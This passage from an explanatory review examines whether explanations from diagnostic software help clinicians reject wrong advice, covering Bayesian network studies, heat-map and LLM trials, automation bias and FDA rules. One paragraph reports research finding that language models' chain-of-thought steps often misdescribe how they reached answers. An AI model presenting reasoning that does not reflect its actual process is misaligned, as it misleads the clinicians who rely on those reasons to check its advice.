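The explanations mainly prevented new mistakes. Without them, some participants added a wrong diagnosis to their list even after seeing ALARM's correct conclusion. Suermondt and Cooper suggested that participants took surprising probabilities into account because the explanations made them more believable.

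The result for confidence is less certain than it appears in the table because it relies on the anaesthetist's informal judgement of participants' planned actions. Participants also chose one of four categories of action, from continuing to monitor the patient to treating the problem. When confidence was measured by these choices, it rose in 24 readings with explanations and 20 without, which is not a significant difference.

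Participants with explanations were also more critical of ALARM, which they thought too simple in 24 readings, compared with 14 for participants without explanations. This is compatible with greater confidence, because an explanation can support a diagnosis well while showing how much the model leaves out. It is the only result in the study that hints at the scepticism designers hoped for. Suermondt and Cooper call the difference statistically significant, but its p-value of 0.10 does not meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

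The main result is also weaker than it looks. The study used Fisher's exact test, which gives a p-value of 0.03 for seven new wrong diagnoses against one only if it counts differences in the hoped-for direction alone. Counting differences in either direction raises the p-value to 0.06.

The analysis also treated the 130 readings as independent, although 13 people made them. The design partly guards against this problem because everyone worked both with and without explanations, so a careless student would have made mistakes in both conditions. But a few people who found ALARM's probabilities confusing without explanations could have made most of the errors. Residents made three of the six readings in which the share of wrong diagnoses grew, and students made the other three, so at least two people were responsible. The paper does not report how many there were.

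### When the computer is always right

Suermondt and Cooper chose only cases in which ALARM's most probable diagnosis was correct, to avoid misleading participants. They acknowledge that better performance in the study therefore meant closer agreement with ALARM. An explanation that made people believe whatever ALARM concluded would have produced the same results as one that helped them judge its conclusions. Doctors A and B in the earlier example, who differed only in how much bad advice they accepted, would have performed equally well in this study.

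How much this gap matters depends on how often the program is wrong. The explanations cut new wrong diagnoses from seven in 65 readings to one, or by about nine per 100. If ALARM were right for 80 of every 100 patients, explanations would prevent about seven wrong diagnoses among those 80. They would do more harm than good only if they caused more than seven among the other 20, a rise of about 37 percentage points. If ALARM were right for only half of the patients, a rise of nine points would cancel the benefit. Explanations that make people more trusting could therefore be worth having with a very accurate program, but not with a mediocre one.

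Suermondt and Cooper's first open question was whether explaining a wrong conclusion would give users false confidence in it or help them reject it. They also suspected that people sometimes used explanations to confirm a diagnosis they already favoured, which would raise confidence even when the person and the program made the same mistake. They wondered whether clinicians would use explanations in practice, since computing them took extra time.

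Two decades later, Šutovský adapted the experiment to include wrong advice. Participants had to detect disease outbreaks from 11 days of simulated emergency department records. One version of the network was correct, and the other had altered probabilities for the symptoms of hepatitis A, so its advice was wrong when that disease was spreading. Participants assessed 16 scenarios, first from the patient counts alone and then with a network's probabilities. In half of the scenarios, the probabilities came with an explanation. Participants could look up the correct probability of each symptom in each disease at any time, so they had a way to detect the altered network.

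This design fills the gap in the 1992 study, but it has limited relevance to doctors. Of the 22 participants, 18 were graduate students, and the diseases had invented labels such as "disease A" so that nobody could use medical knowledge. Doctors often use that knowledge when they reject a program's advice.

### Clinicians and the risk of bleeding

Kyrimi and colleagues worked on a network that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot properly, during an injured patient's first ten minutes in hospital. Like INSITE, their method removes each finding in turn. To measure how far the probabilities move from one set, p, to another, q, it uses the Hellinger distance:

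distance = √( ½ × Σ (√p − √q)² )

For the woman with peritonitis and bleeding, removing the bleeding gives a distance of 0.27, and removing the peritonitis gives about half that. The measure gives a larger distance for a change from 0.90 to 0.91 than for one from 0.50 to 0.51, because a probability near 1 represents near certainty. The program starts with a strict cut-off for importance and relaxes it until the explanation includes at least half of the findings. In INSITE, the user had to set the cut-off, which is impractical in an emergency.

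The explanation has three levels of detail. In one example, the patient has an 11% risk of coagulopathy, slightly above the average for trauma patients. The first level lists the findings that raise the risk, including blood in the chest and a low level of consciousness, and those that lower it, such as a systolic blood pressure of 168. The second level shows how the findings changed the model's estimates of two things nobody has measured directly, injury severity and oxygen supply to the tissues. The third lists the findings that influenced each estimate.

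Sixteen clinicians each assessed ten real cases, first alone and then with the model's prediction, which came with an explanation for half of the cases. Other clinicians had picked the cases in advance and kept only those the model classified correctly, so this study couldn't detect over-reliance either.

Clinicians trusted the prediction no more when it came with an explanation (p = 0.82), and found it no more useful for confirming or revising their opinions. None of the information changed what they planned to do. Kyrimi and colleagues point out that the clinicians were very experienced, that the predictions nearly always matched their expectations, and that the first steps in treating a badly injured patient are much the same whatever the model predicts.

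One of the five comparisons between predictions with and without explanations favoured the explanations. For patients who had coagulopathy, clinicians gave higher estimates of the risk when they saw an explanation (p = 0.048). If explanations had no effect, five independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time.

The result for patients without coagulopathy makes the finding harder to interpret. The researchers tested whether explanations lowered clinicians' estimates for these patients and reported a p-value of 0.98. If the test was two-sided, the estimates barely changed. If it was one-sided, as the wording suggests, they probably rose. Explanations would then have raised estimates for both groups, which would look like an improvement only among the patients who turned out to have coagulopathy.

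The study also compared the explanations with the findings that clinicians had considered important. In 71% of responses, the explanation included at least half of those findings. This measure is generous because it did not penalise explanations for including other findings, so a program that listed every finding would have scored 100%.

Clinicians rated about 65% of the explanations as clear. They liked the short first level of explanation but found the third too complicated. One clinician, much like the Danish psychologists, described the model as "reassuring when agrees with my prediction". Another asked whether a lactate level of 4.5 would count against coagulopathy and 4.6 in favour of it. Designers hoped explanations would prompt this sort of question, since a sharp cut-off can mislead when a patient's result is close to it.

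### Which explanations people prefer

*What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (Butz, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways of explaining the same network. The researchers wanted to help doctors, but their 20 participants came from various professions. Butz explains in her doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks* (2024), that medical professionals were hard to recruit, especially during the pandemic. The team therefore replaced medicine with a murder case that anyone could follow. Participants played a detective investigating the death of a man with stab wounds, and saw the plain network as well as the four explanations.

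Eleven people said the plain network gave them the most insight, while only four chose the most popular explanation, which presented the evidence as competing stories about what had happened. Twelve people reached a conclusion from that explanation without doubts. Participants also tended to talk about stories when describing the other methods, which fits Henrion and Druzdzel's observation that people reason by comparing stories. But the murder network was originally designed for the story method, so the comparison was not entirely fair.

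The three-level method of Kyrimi and colleagues did worst. Eleven participants called it the most confusing, and 13 could not reach a conclusion from it. The clinicians who had rated it fairly clear were reading about injuries they treated every day, whereas these participants had to learn what the "levels" meant while working on a murder case.

None of these results measures whether anyone understood the network correctly. Butz writes that the study looked at whether people confidently said they understood, regardless of whether they did. The abstract of the journal version, *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), also refers to "perceived understanding".

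A newer method explains each path through the network separately. For example, if an X-ray is abnormal and the patient does not have tuberculosis, the first part of the explanation is that the X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" more likely. The second part is that ruling out tuberculosis makes cancer the more likely of the two. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with Kyrimi's and with a plain statement of the result. Twenty-five people who worked in computer science and engineering took part, but four were excluded because they had misunderstood the task or rushed it. The other 21 found the new method significantly more useful for understanding the network's reasoning.

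However, the explanation only partly reflects the network's calculation. The program estimates the strength of each path with a shortcut. When Sevilla and colleagues used those strengths to reconstruct the network's probabilities, the results were usually in the right order but were off by 0.07 to 0.14 on average, and the program tended to overstate the evidence. Its wording is also imprecise. "Strongly" covers any change in the log odds between 1 and 10, which, with natural logarithms, means multiplying the odds by anything from 2.7 to 22,000. Someone who finds such an explanation helpful may still become too confident in the conclusion.

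In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín tested the same method on 124 members of the public and analysed the answers of 88. In one scenario, a car with anti-lock brakes but no airbags had been in an accident that led to medical costs of about $10,000. These facts raised the network's probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants rated this prediction, then read an explanation and answered new questions. Most agreed that the explanation helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust in it.

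Every participant saw the explanation second, and no comparison group saw the same prediction twice without an explanation. Participants also reported how their own trust had changed, which is less reliable than measuring trust before and after. Some read critically, noticing that the text used words such as "weakly" for changes that looked large on the diagram and asking where the starting probabilities had come from.

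### How people misread Bayesian networks

Babakov and colleagues gave participants a short introduction to Bayesian networks and then a five-question quiz. Only 65% could pick out an example of a node, the part of the diagram that represents a variable. Twenty-two people confused a node with a probability, and 16 chose an arrow. When asked what a network about lung cancer implied, seven read an arrow backwards and answered that cancer causes smoking. Another 15 thought that an abnormal X-ray could not change any other probability because no arrows led out of it. If that were true, the network could not use test results to diagnose disease. The researchers excluded the 25 people with the lowest quiz scores from their main analysis, so the favourable ratings there come from people who already understood the basics.

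*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) cites research from the same year in which even experts could not predict how evidence would travel along a long path, or which of several paths would have more influence. It also cites evidence that people struggle with conditional probability tables. Henrion and Druzdzel's volunteers had reasoned well about Harry's sneeze, but the situation was familiar and they did not have to interpret a diagram.

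Nyberg and colleagues tested understanding directly. They recruited people online in the UK, taught them about Bayesian networks and required them to score at least half marks on a practice section. They randomly divided the 124 people who completed the study into four groups. One group saw only the network and its probabilities, and the others also had a verbal explanation, a visual one with coloured and animated arrows, or both. Participants earned 25p for each correct answer, and the study took a median of 54 minutes.

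One of the two test networks concerned Dermascare, a fictitious skin condition linked to visiting Podunk Beach. Learning that a person had used a certain sunscreen raised the probability of Dermascare by 28 percentage points. Sunscreen users were more likely to have been to the beach, which added 32 points, while the sunscreen's slight protective effect subtracted four. Someone who looked only at the direct arrow from sunscreen to Dermascare would have expected the probability to fall. The verbal explanation described both paths and the overall result.

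The table compares each explanation with the plain network. An odds ratio above 1 means people with the explanation were more likely to answer correctly.

| Question | Verbal | Visual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does a finding change the probability? | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| How does one finding alter the effect of another? | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Through which paths does a finding have its effect? | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

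These effects are large. If 40% of people answered a question correctly with the plain network, an odds ratio of 13.5 would raise that to 90%. Across the three kinds of question, explanations added between 0.21 and 0.51 marks per question, where a correct answer earned one mark. Combining words and pictures helped more than pictures alone on the first kind of question. The evidence that it helped more than words alone is weaker. The paper reports that difference as significant for questions about paths, but the p-value in its detailed table is 0.075.

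Most of the murder detectives said the plain network gave them the most insight, but in this study people who had only the plain network answered the most questions wrongly. A diagram of labelled boxes and arrows may therefore look easier to understand than it is, though the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different participants and networks.

However, the explanations often contained the answer. A participant asked how much the sunscreen changed the probability could find the words "moderately increases" in the text. Nyberg and colleagues therefore included three questions that required further reasoning. For example, participants had to work out what would happen if they also learned that the person had eaten an ice cream sold mainly at the beach. The explanation described the path through the beach, on which the answer depends, but did not mention ice cream.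 The researchers detected no benefit from any of the explanations on these questions, though with only three questions they could have missed a small benefit.

Doctors need this kind of reasoning when they suspect that a program is wrong. They have to work out how its conclusion would change if a finding were mistaken, or if the patient had a disease that the network leaves out. An explanation that only helps people report what the network did would not be enough. Nyberg and colleagues defined the correct answers by what the network implied, so their experiment could not have tested whether participants rejected bad advice.

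### The missing experiment

| Study | Participants | What it measured | Wrong advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suermondt and Cooper | 13 anaesthesia residents and medical students | Diagnoses, planned actions, opinions | No |
| Šutovský | 22, mostly graduate students | Assessments of simulated outbreaks | Yes |
| Kyrimi and colleagues | 16 clinicians | Risk estimates, planned actions, stated trust | No |
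| Butz and colleagues | 20 people from various professions | Stated understanding | No |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 25 computer scientists and engineers | Stated preferences | No |
| Babakov and colleagues | 124 members of the public | Stated understanding and trust | No |
| Nyberg and colleagues | 124 members of the public | Correct answers about the network | No |

For a thesis at the University of Pavia, Orlowska surveyed ten clinicians at a local hospital, who compared a Bayesian network designed to be explainable with two methods of explaining individual predictions. One method, Shapley values, scores how much each piece of information contributed to a prediction. The survey covered the clinicians' perceptions and preferences, so it does not fill the gap in the table. None of these studies gave clinicians wrong advice from a Bayesian network and explained it to only some of them, although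 researchers have done this with machine-learning models.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the 1992 study, in which Suermondt and Cooper had 65 readings per group, all with correct advice. About 34% of Goddard's GPs who started with the right answer abandoned it after bad advice. Suppose explanations halved this figure to 17%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need, in each group, about 100 readings where the clinician was right at first and the program was wrong. If clinicians are right at first in half of the cases, each group would need 200 readings with wrong advice, and more if the same person supplies several.

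The experiment would also have to separate data-entry mistakes, which an explanation can reveal, from double-counted evidence, which it usually hides. An average across both kinds of error might show no effect even if explanations helped doctors catch data-entry mistakes and made them more confident in results based on double-counted evidence.

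## Clinician experiments with explained machine-learning advice

Machine-learning models learn their calculations from large numbers of examples. Researchers have given clinicians wrong advice from such models and explained the advice to only some of them. The experiment usually cited is a trial from the University of Michigan. Nobody had run this kind of experiment with a Bayesian network.

### A biased model and its heat maps

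*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at each patient's chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. Their baseline accuracy, measured on the two cases they judged alone, was 73.0%. In three of the other six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants (226) also saw an explanation, a heat map highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

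| Model's predictions | Change from baseline, no explanation | Change from baseline, with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by about a fifth, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps may have removed more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse. The result doesn't prove that heat maps are useless, but it does rule out that they cancelled nearly all of the harm.

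On the averages in the table, the unexplained model would do more harm than good if its predictions were biased in more than about 20% of cases. With heat maps, the threshold would be about 33%, though both estimates are rough.

The heat maps contained the clue that clinicians needed. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the maps marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The maps looked different when the advice was bad, so the clinicians must have misunderstood them, not seen why bone was the wrong place to look, or not acted on their doubts. A coloured patch shows where the model detected something but not what it detected, and a clinician could easily think that a patch over a rib referred to the lung behind it.

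### Traces, heat maps and written reasons

The older systems' explanations were faithful because of how the programs worked. A naive Bayes table listed every weight used to reach a conclusion, and MYCIN's WHY command printed the rule the program was using.

An image model may combine millions of learned numbers, too many for a short list to show how it reached a result. A heat map comes from a second calculation, which estimates how much each part of the image mattered. Many methods estimate this from how the result would change if each pixel changed slightly. These methods can miss two findings when either would be enough on its own, as INSITE could when it removed findings one at a time. A heat map may therefore leave blank both of the shadows that point to pneumonia.

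Some methods handle this case better. The sleep study *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* used one called DeepLift, which compares activity inside the model with its activity on a reference input. To simplify the display, however, the study showed users only evidence that favoured the model's conclusion and passed a threshold. Users had no equivalent of the column in GLADYS that listed evidence against a diagnosis.

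Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write out reasons in ordinary English. Many now generate a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before their answer. The steps affect the answer because the model uses them as input for what it writes next. But Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, cite studies in which the steps did not describe how the model had reached its answer. They add that users often see only a summary of the steps, which a smaller model may have written. They also cite evidence that an explanation can increase trust even when its content is random, and they want developers to stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs.

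That recommendation goes too far if doctors can use the reasons without believing that they describe how the model works. A radiologist who reads that a mass has a calcified rim can look for it on the scan. If the rim isn't there, the radiologist has found a problem, however the model reached its diagnosis. A faithful explanation may offer less to check, as MYCIN's tetracycline rule did by leaving out the medical reason. But a language model can also write a plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis using only true statements about the patient.

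### Which form of explanation helps

The most favourable recent result for written explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, in one of three formats. The researchers left the model's mistakes in the advice.

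| Format of the advice | Model's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

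The ranges in the last column separate wrong diagnoses that came with a correct explanation from those that came with an incorrect one. This split is impossible in a naive Bayes table, because the weights that explain the conclusion also add up to it. GPT-4 could give a correct explanation with a wrong diagnosis, and radiologists accepted somewhat more wrong diagnoses when the explanation was also wrong.

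Radiologists accepted 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw its step-by-step reasoning, about the same as when they saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. These figures don't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists shown the reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those shown only a diagnosis, but they also had better advice. GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when asked to reason in steps, which alone would have raised the accuracy of a radiologist who copied every answer by five percentage points.

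The researchers tried to correct for this in two ways. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right. But when they kept only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the difference was not significant. The reasoning may have helped radiologists accept good advice, but the study provides little evidence that it protected them from bad advice.

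Radiologists shown a list of five diagnoses followed a wrong first suggestion most of the time. This is the more surprising failure, because doctors are trained to consider alternatives and the right answer was somewhere on the list in 80% of cases. The gap between formats is large, though some of it may come from harder images, since the formats went wrong on different cases. The short reasons beside each diagnosis may have made the whole list look well considered.

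*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also tested the effect of showing physicians a model's chain of thought. The physicians answered once alone, again after seeing the model's response, and a third time after reading its reasoning and analysis. When the response was biased, their second answers tended to stay the same or get worse, and reading the reasoning did not reduce this effect. They also rated biased responses more negatively, so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong. The study is weak evidence of over-reliance because an unchanged answer may mean that a physician sensibly ignored the model, and because the confidence intervals are very wide.

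Heat maps have added little in other experiments too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right in 82.5% of cases, compared with 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. Adding the heat map did not significantly improve accuracy over the prediction alone.

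### Citations and the cost of checking

According to the verification-cost account, an explanation should help most when it makes an answer quick to check. Links to published sources seem well suited to this, since doctors can read a guideline paragraph much faster than they can work through a difficult case.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested such links with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Their program, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then uses a language model to write an answer with links to its sources. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question they then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. CORA was wrong about one time in eight. Physicians' accuracy rose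 from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The study recorded answers before and after the advice, so its results fit the two-by-two table of reliance.

| | Right advice, first answer wrong (171) | Wrong advice, first answer right (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician gave up the first answer for CORA's | Appropriate reliance: 110 (64%) | Over-reliance: 17 (35%) |
| Physician did not | Disuse: 61 (36%) | Appropriate rejection: 31 (65%) |

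Goddard's GPs followed 38% of the good advice that could have helped them and 34% of the bad advice that could have hurt them. The dermatologists followed far more of the good advice and about the same share of the bad, so they were much better at telling the two apart. Unlike the GPs, they had sources to read, but their specialty and task were also different.

The physicians changed their answers much more often when they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and they were wrong, they switched in 77% of cases where they saw such support and 34% where they saw none. When CORA was wrong and they were right, they gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases where they saw support and two of 25 where they saw none.

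It was reasonable for doctors to rely on the sources. When most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting source, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. A doctor who accepted only answers with a supporting source would catch many mistakes, but the ones they missed would be those that looked best supported. A source can also support the program's claim and still not apply to the patient. Reading the source is quick, but deciding whether it applies takes the expertise that the doctor hoped to get from the program.

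The study cannot show that the links caused these differences, because every physician saw the sources and no group received the same answers without links. Physicians who had already been persuaded by CORA's answer may have been more likely to see support for it in the sources.

Over-reliance was also the smaller problem in this study. The physicians lost 17 right answers by following wrong advice and missed 61 by rejecting right advice, mainly because CORA gave much more right advice than wrong. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cabitza and others in which disuse was likewise more common and more harmful than over-reliance. Explanations that only made doctors more suspicious would make disuse worse.

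### Advice before or after the doctor's own judgement

Miller and Masarie wanted doctors to form an opinion first and have the computer criticise it. The sleep study tested something similar. Eight professionals marked arousals, or brief disturbances of sleep, on overnight recordings. They worked without help, with a model that showed only its conclusions, or with a transparent version that also showed its confidence, its decision threshold and the signals it had used. They received the help either from the start or after marking a recording, as a check on their work.

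Transparent help worked best when scorers used it to check a recording they had already scored. Used this way, it improved the median accuracy in marking individual arousals by about 30% compared with the unexplained version. A scorer who has finished a recording needs to look closely only where the model disagrees, and an explanation is most useful there. But checking afterwards took longer than having help from the start, which most of the eight scorers preferred. Seven said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

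Eight people is a small sample, even though each scored about 12 hours of recordings. The researchers also used the same clinical standard to train the model and to compare the scorers with unaided experts. Moving towards the model's answers would therefore tend to raise a person's score, whether or not they had understood the explanation. The main results do not separate cases where the model's advice was right from cases where it was wrong.

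Other evidence on timing is divided. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies and found only one that had varied whether clinicians saw the advice before or after making their own assessment. Clinicians in that study did better when they saw the advice first. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from language models, describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. If the advice is usually better than the doctor's own judgement, seeing it first may help simply because the doctor follows it more.

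Researchers can measure this pull when the answer is a number. The weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, then sees a program's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the pathologist has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This is sensible if the program is about as accurate as the pathologist and makes different mistakes. But if the program is badly wrong, the same weighting carries half of its error into the final estimate.

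In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a program's estimates. In a statistical model that treated the final figure as a weighted average, the program's estimate counted nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one. Its influence grew when the experts had limited time. Wrong advice overturned a correct assessment in about 7% of cases, within the 6% to 11% range that Goddard's review found in older studies. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

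Participants in the pathology study saw no explanations, but its result on time pressure is still relevant to the case for explanations, because hurried doctors give the advice more weight and have less time to read the reasons for it.

### Experience and training

Experience only partly protects doctors from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the full results for the 27 radiologists in the mammogram experiment described earlier. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones, and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions came without explanations. The first ten were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

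Experienced pathologists also depended less on the program in Rosbach's study. But people who trust a program less may reject its good advice as well as its bad advice. In Jackson's review, four of five studies found that experts trusted AI less or thought it less helpful than non-experts did. Of the studies that compared how much AI improved each group's performance, nine found similar gains, six found larger gains for non-experts and two found larger gains for experts. A doctor who is already more accurate than the program has little to gain from its advice.

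It is less clear who benefits from explanations. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the model's answer was uncertain. This may be because judging a doubtful explanation takes medical knowledge. But in another study, the experts who found the explanations useful did worse. The sleep researchers cite a 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly.

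*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested whether doctors trained in AI would still be misled by its errors. It recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models. The course covered how to write instructions for a model and how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

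The group with planted errors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. It also averaged lower on a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, at 73.3% compared with 84.9%. Only half of its cases contained an error, so if the other half were unaffected, the planted errors lowered top-diagnosis accuracy by about 29 percentage points in the cases that had them.

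Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants did so. The loss among those who read the wrong advice may therefore have been larger than the loss measured across all participants. Qazi and colleagues' trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable, but it had no comparison group of untrained physicians, so the course may still have made them less vulnerable.

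### Mixed results, and a test of feedback

In some experiments, explanations worked as their designers hoped. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In two studies, explanations made clinicians trust the AI less when its advice was wrong, and in two they made clinicians accept more of its correct advice. In three studies, including one of the two in which clinicians accepted more correct advice, clinicians were more likely to make mistakes when wrong advice came with an explanation.

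Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and reached a more favourable conclusion than Jackson and colleagues. Of the 53 studies that dealt with explanations or with showing the AI's uncertainty, 38 reported that these features made the AI easier to interpret and diagnosis more accurate. But 22, including some of the same studies, found that the format mattered, with some styles adding to clinicians' mental workload or leading them to rely on the AI too much. The review included small studies, while Jackson and colleagues required at least 30 participants, which may explain part of the difference.

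Neither tally shows how large the effects were, and studies of doctors reading heat maps reveal little about how doctors respond to a written argument or a list of sources. Most of the evidence comes from artificial settings. Only two of the 45 studies in Jackson's review took place in real clinical care, and 12 used simulated AI whose advice the researchers had chosen. Researchers who plant errors usually plant many, because a realistic error rate would require far more participants. Doctors who use a program that is wrong once in 50 cases might be less watchful than people in these experiments, or might have learned from long use where it tends to fail.

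Jackson and colleagues found no study that gave clinicians feedback on how well they were using AI, but a pilot experiment published later in 2026 did. For *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online panel that did not check their credentials. Each participant assessed 21 short cases with recommendations from a language model, which were right in ten cases and deliberately wrong in 11. After every decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct, and they won or lost points.

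Participants accepted 84% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. Before they knew which recommendations were wrong, they also reported trusting the wrong ones less, by about 0.8 points on average on a seven-point scale. Strong and colleagues found that 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust relied mainly on asking people about it. In this experiment, that method would have made participants seem better at telling good advice from bad than they were.

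Choudhury and colleagues did not compare explained with unexplained advice or record what participants would have decided alone. Some of the wrong recommendations may have matched mistakes that participants would have made anyway. The order of right and wrong advice was also fixed. With these limits, the results give only a rough idea of whether feedback helped. The first wrong recommendation came in the fifth case, after four correct ones, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. Participants then knew that the program made mistakes, but they accepted 51% of the next ten wrong recommendations. The later cases may have been harder, but the results show no sign that learning about each error helped participants recognise the next one.

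## Oversight rules that rely on explanation

In the United States, medical software can be exempt from regulation as a device if a person can inspect its advice. The European Union requires makers of high-risk AI systems to make such inspection possible, among other duties.

### The American exemption

In December 2016 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software outside that definition avoids review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can require evidence that a device is safe and effective before it is sold.

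To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results. It must support the decisions of health professionals, not patients. Its maker must intend it to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

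The fourth criterion replaces the regulator's review with an opportunity for the doctor to check the advice. Congress did not ask for evidence that doctors use this opportunity, or that they catch mistakes when they do.

The FDA interprets the criteria in nonbinding guidance. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, traces that guidance from a first draft in 2017 to the current version of January 2026. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), makers should identify the intended users and patients and the information the software needs. They should describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant unknowns, such as missing or unexpected data.

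Much of this goes beyond explaining a calculation, and some of it would have been more useful to doctors than an explanation. A surgeon elsewhere could have learned from a description of the clinical studies, but not from the table of weights, that the abdominal pain program had performed best in Leeds.

In one FDA example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion. It was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but it doesn't adequately disclose which parts of the patient's record it uses, how the cases were distributed across sites and ethnic groups, or which variables most influenced its suggestions. In another example, software that ranks treatments for depression fails partly because it doesn't give doctors the full reports of the studies behind its ranking. Supplying the reports would remove that objection, but doctors might not read them,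 any more than they read the articles cited in McDonald's reminders.

The FDA is stricter about urgent decisions because it does not accept that a doctor with little time can independently review advice, and it cites automation bias as a reason. This fits the finding that pathologists in a hurry gave more weight to a program's estimates. One of the FDA's examples of a regulated device uses ECG reports and blood tests to look for possible heart attacks. A computer version of the chest-pain instrument would probably be regulated as a device too, even though its arithmetic fits on one page. GLADYS, which dealt with non-acute stomach complaints, would have a better chance of exemption.

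The boundary is unclear, however. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". The agency's examples help a little. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but the rules apply if the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

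The FDA also treats a list of options as less directive than a single answer, although it tolerates a single answer when only one is clinically appropriate. That distinction needs testing, because the radiologists in Spitzer's experiment accepted a wrong first suggestion more often when it came at the top of a list of five. Software that reads scans falls outside the exemption, but doctors might respond the same way to lists from other software.

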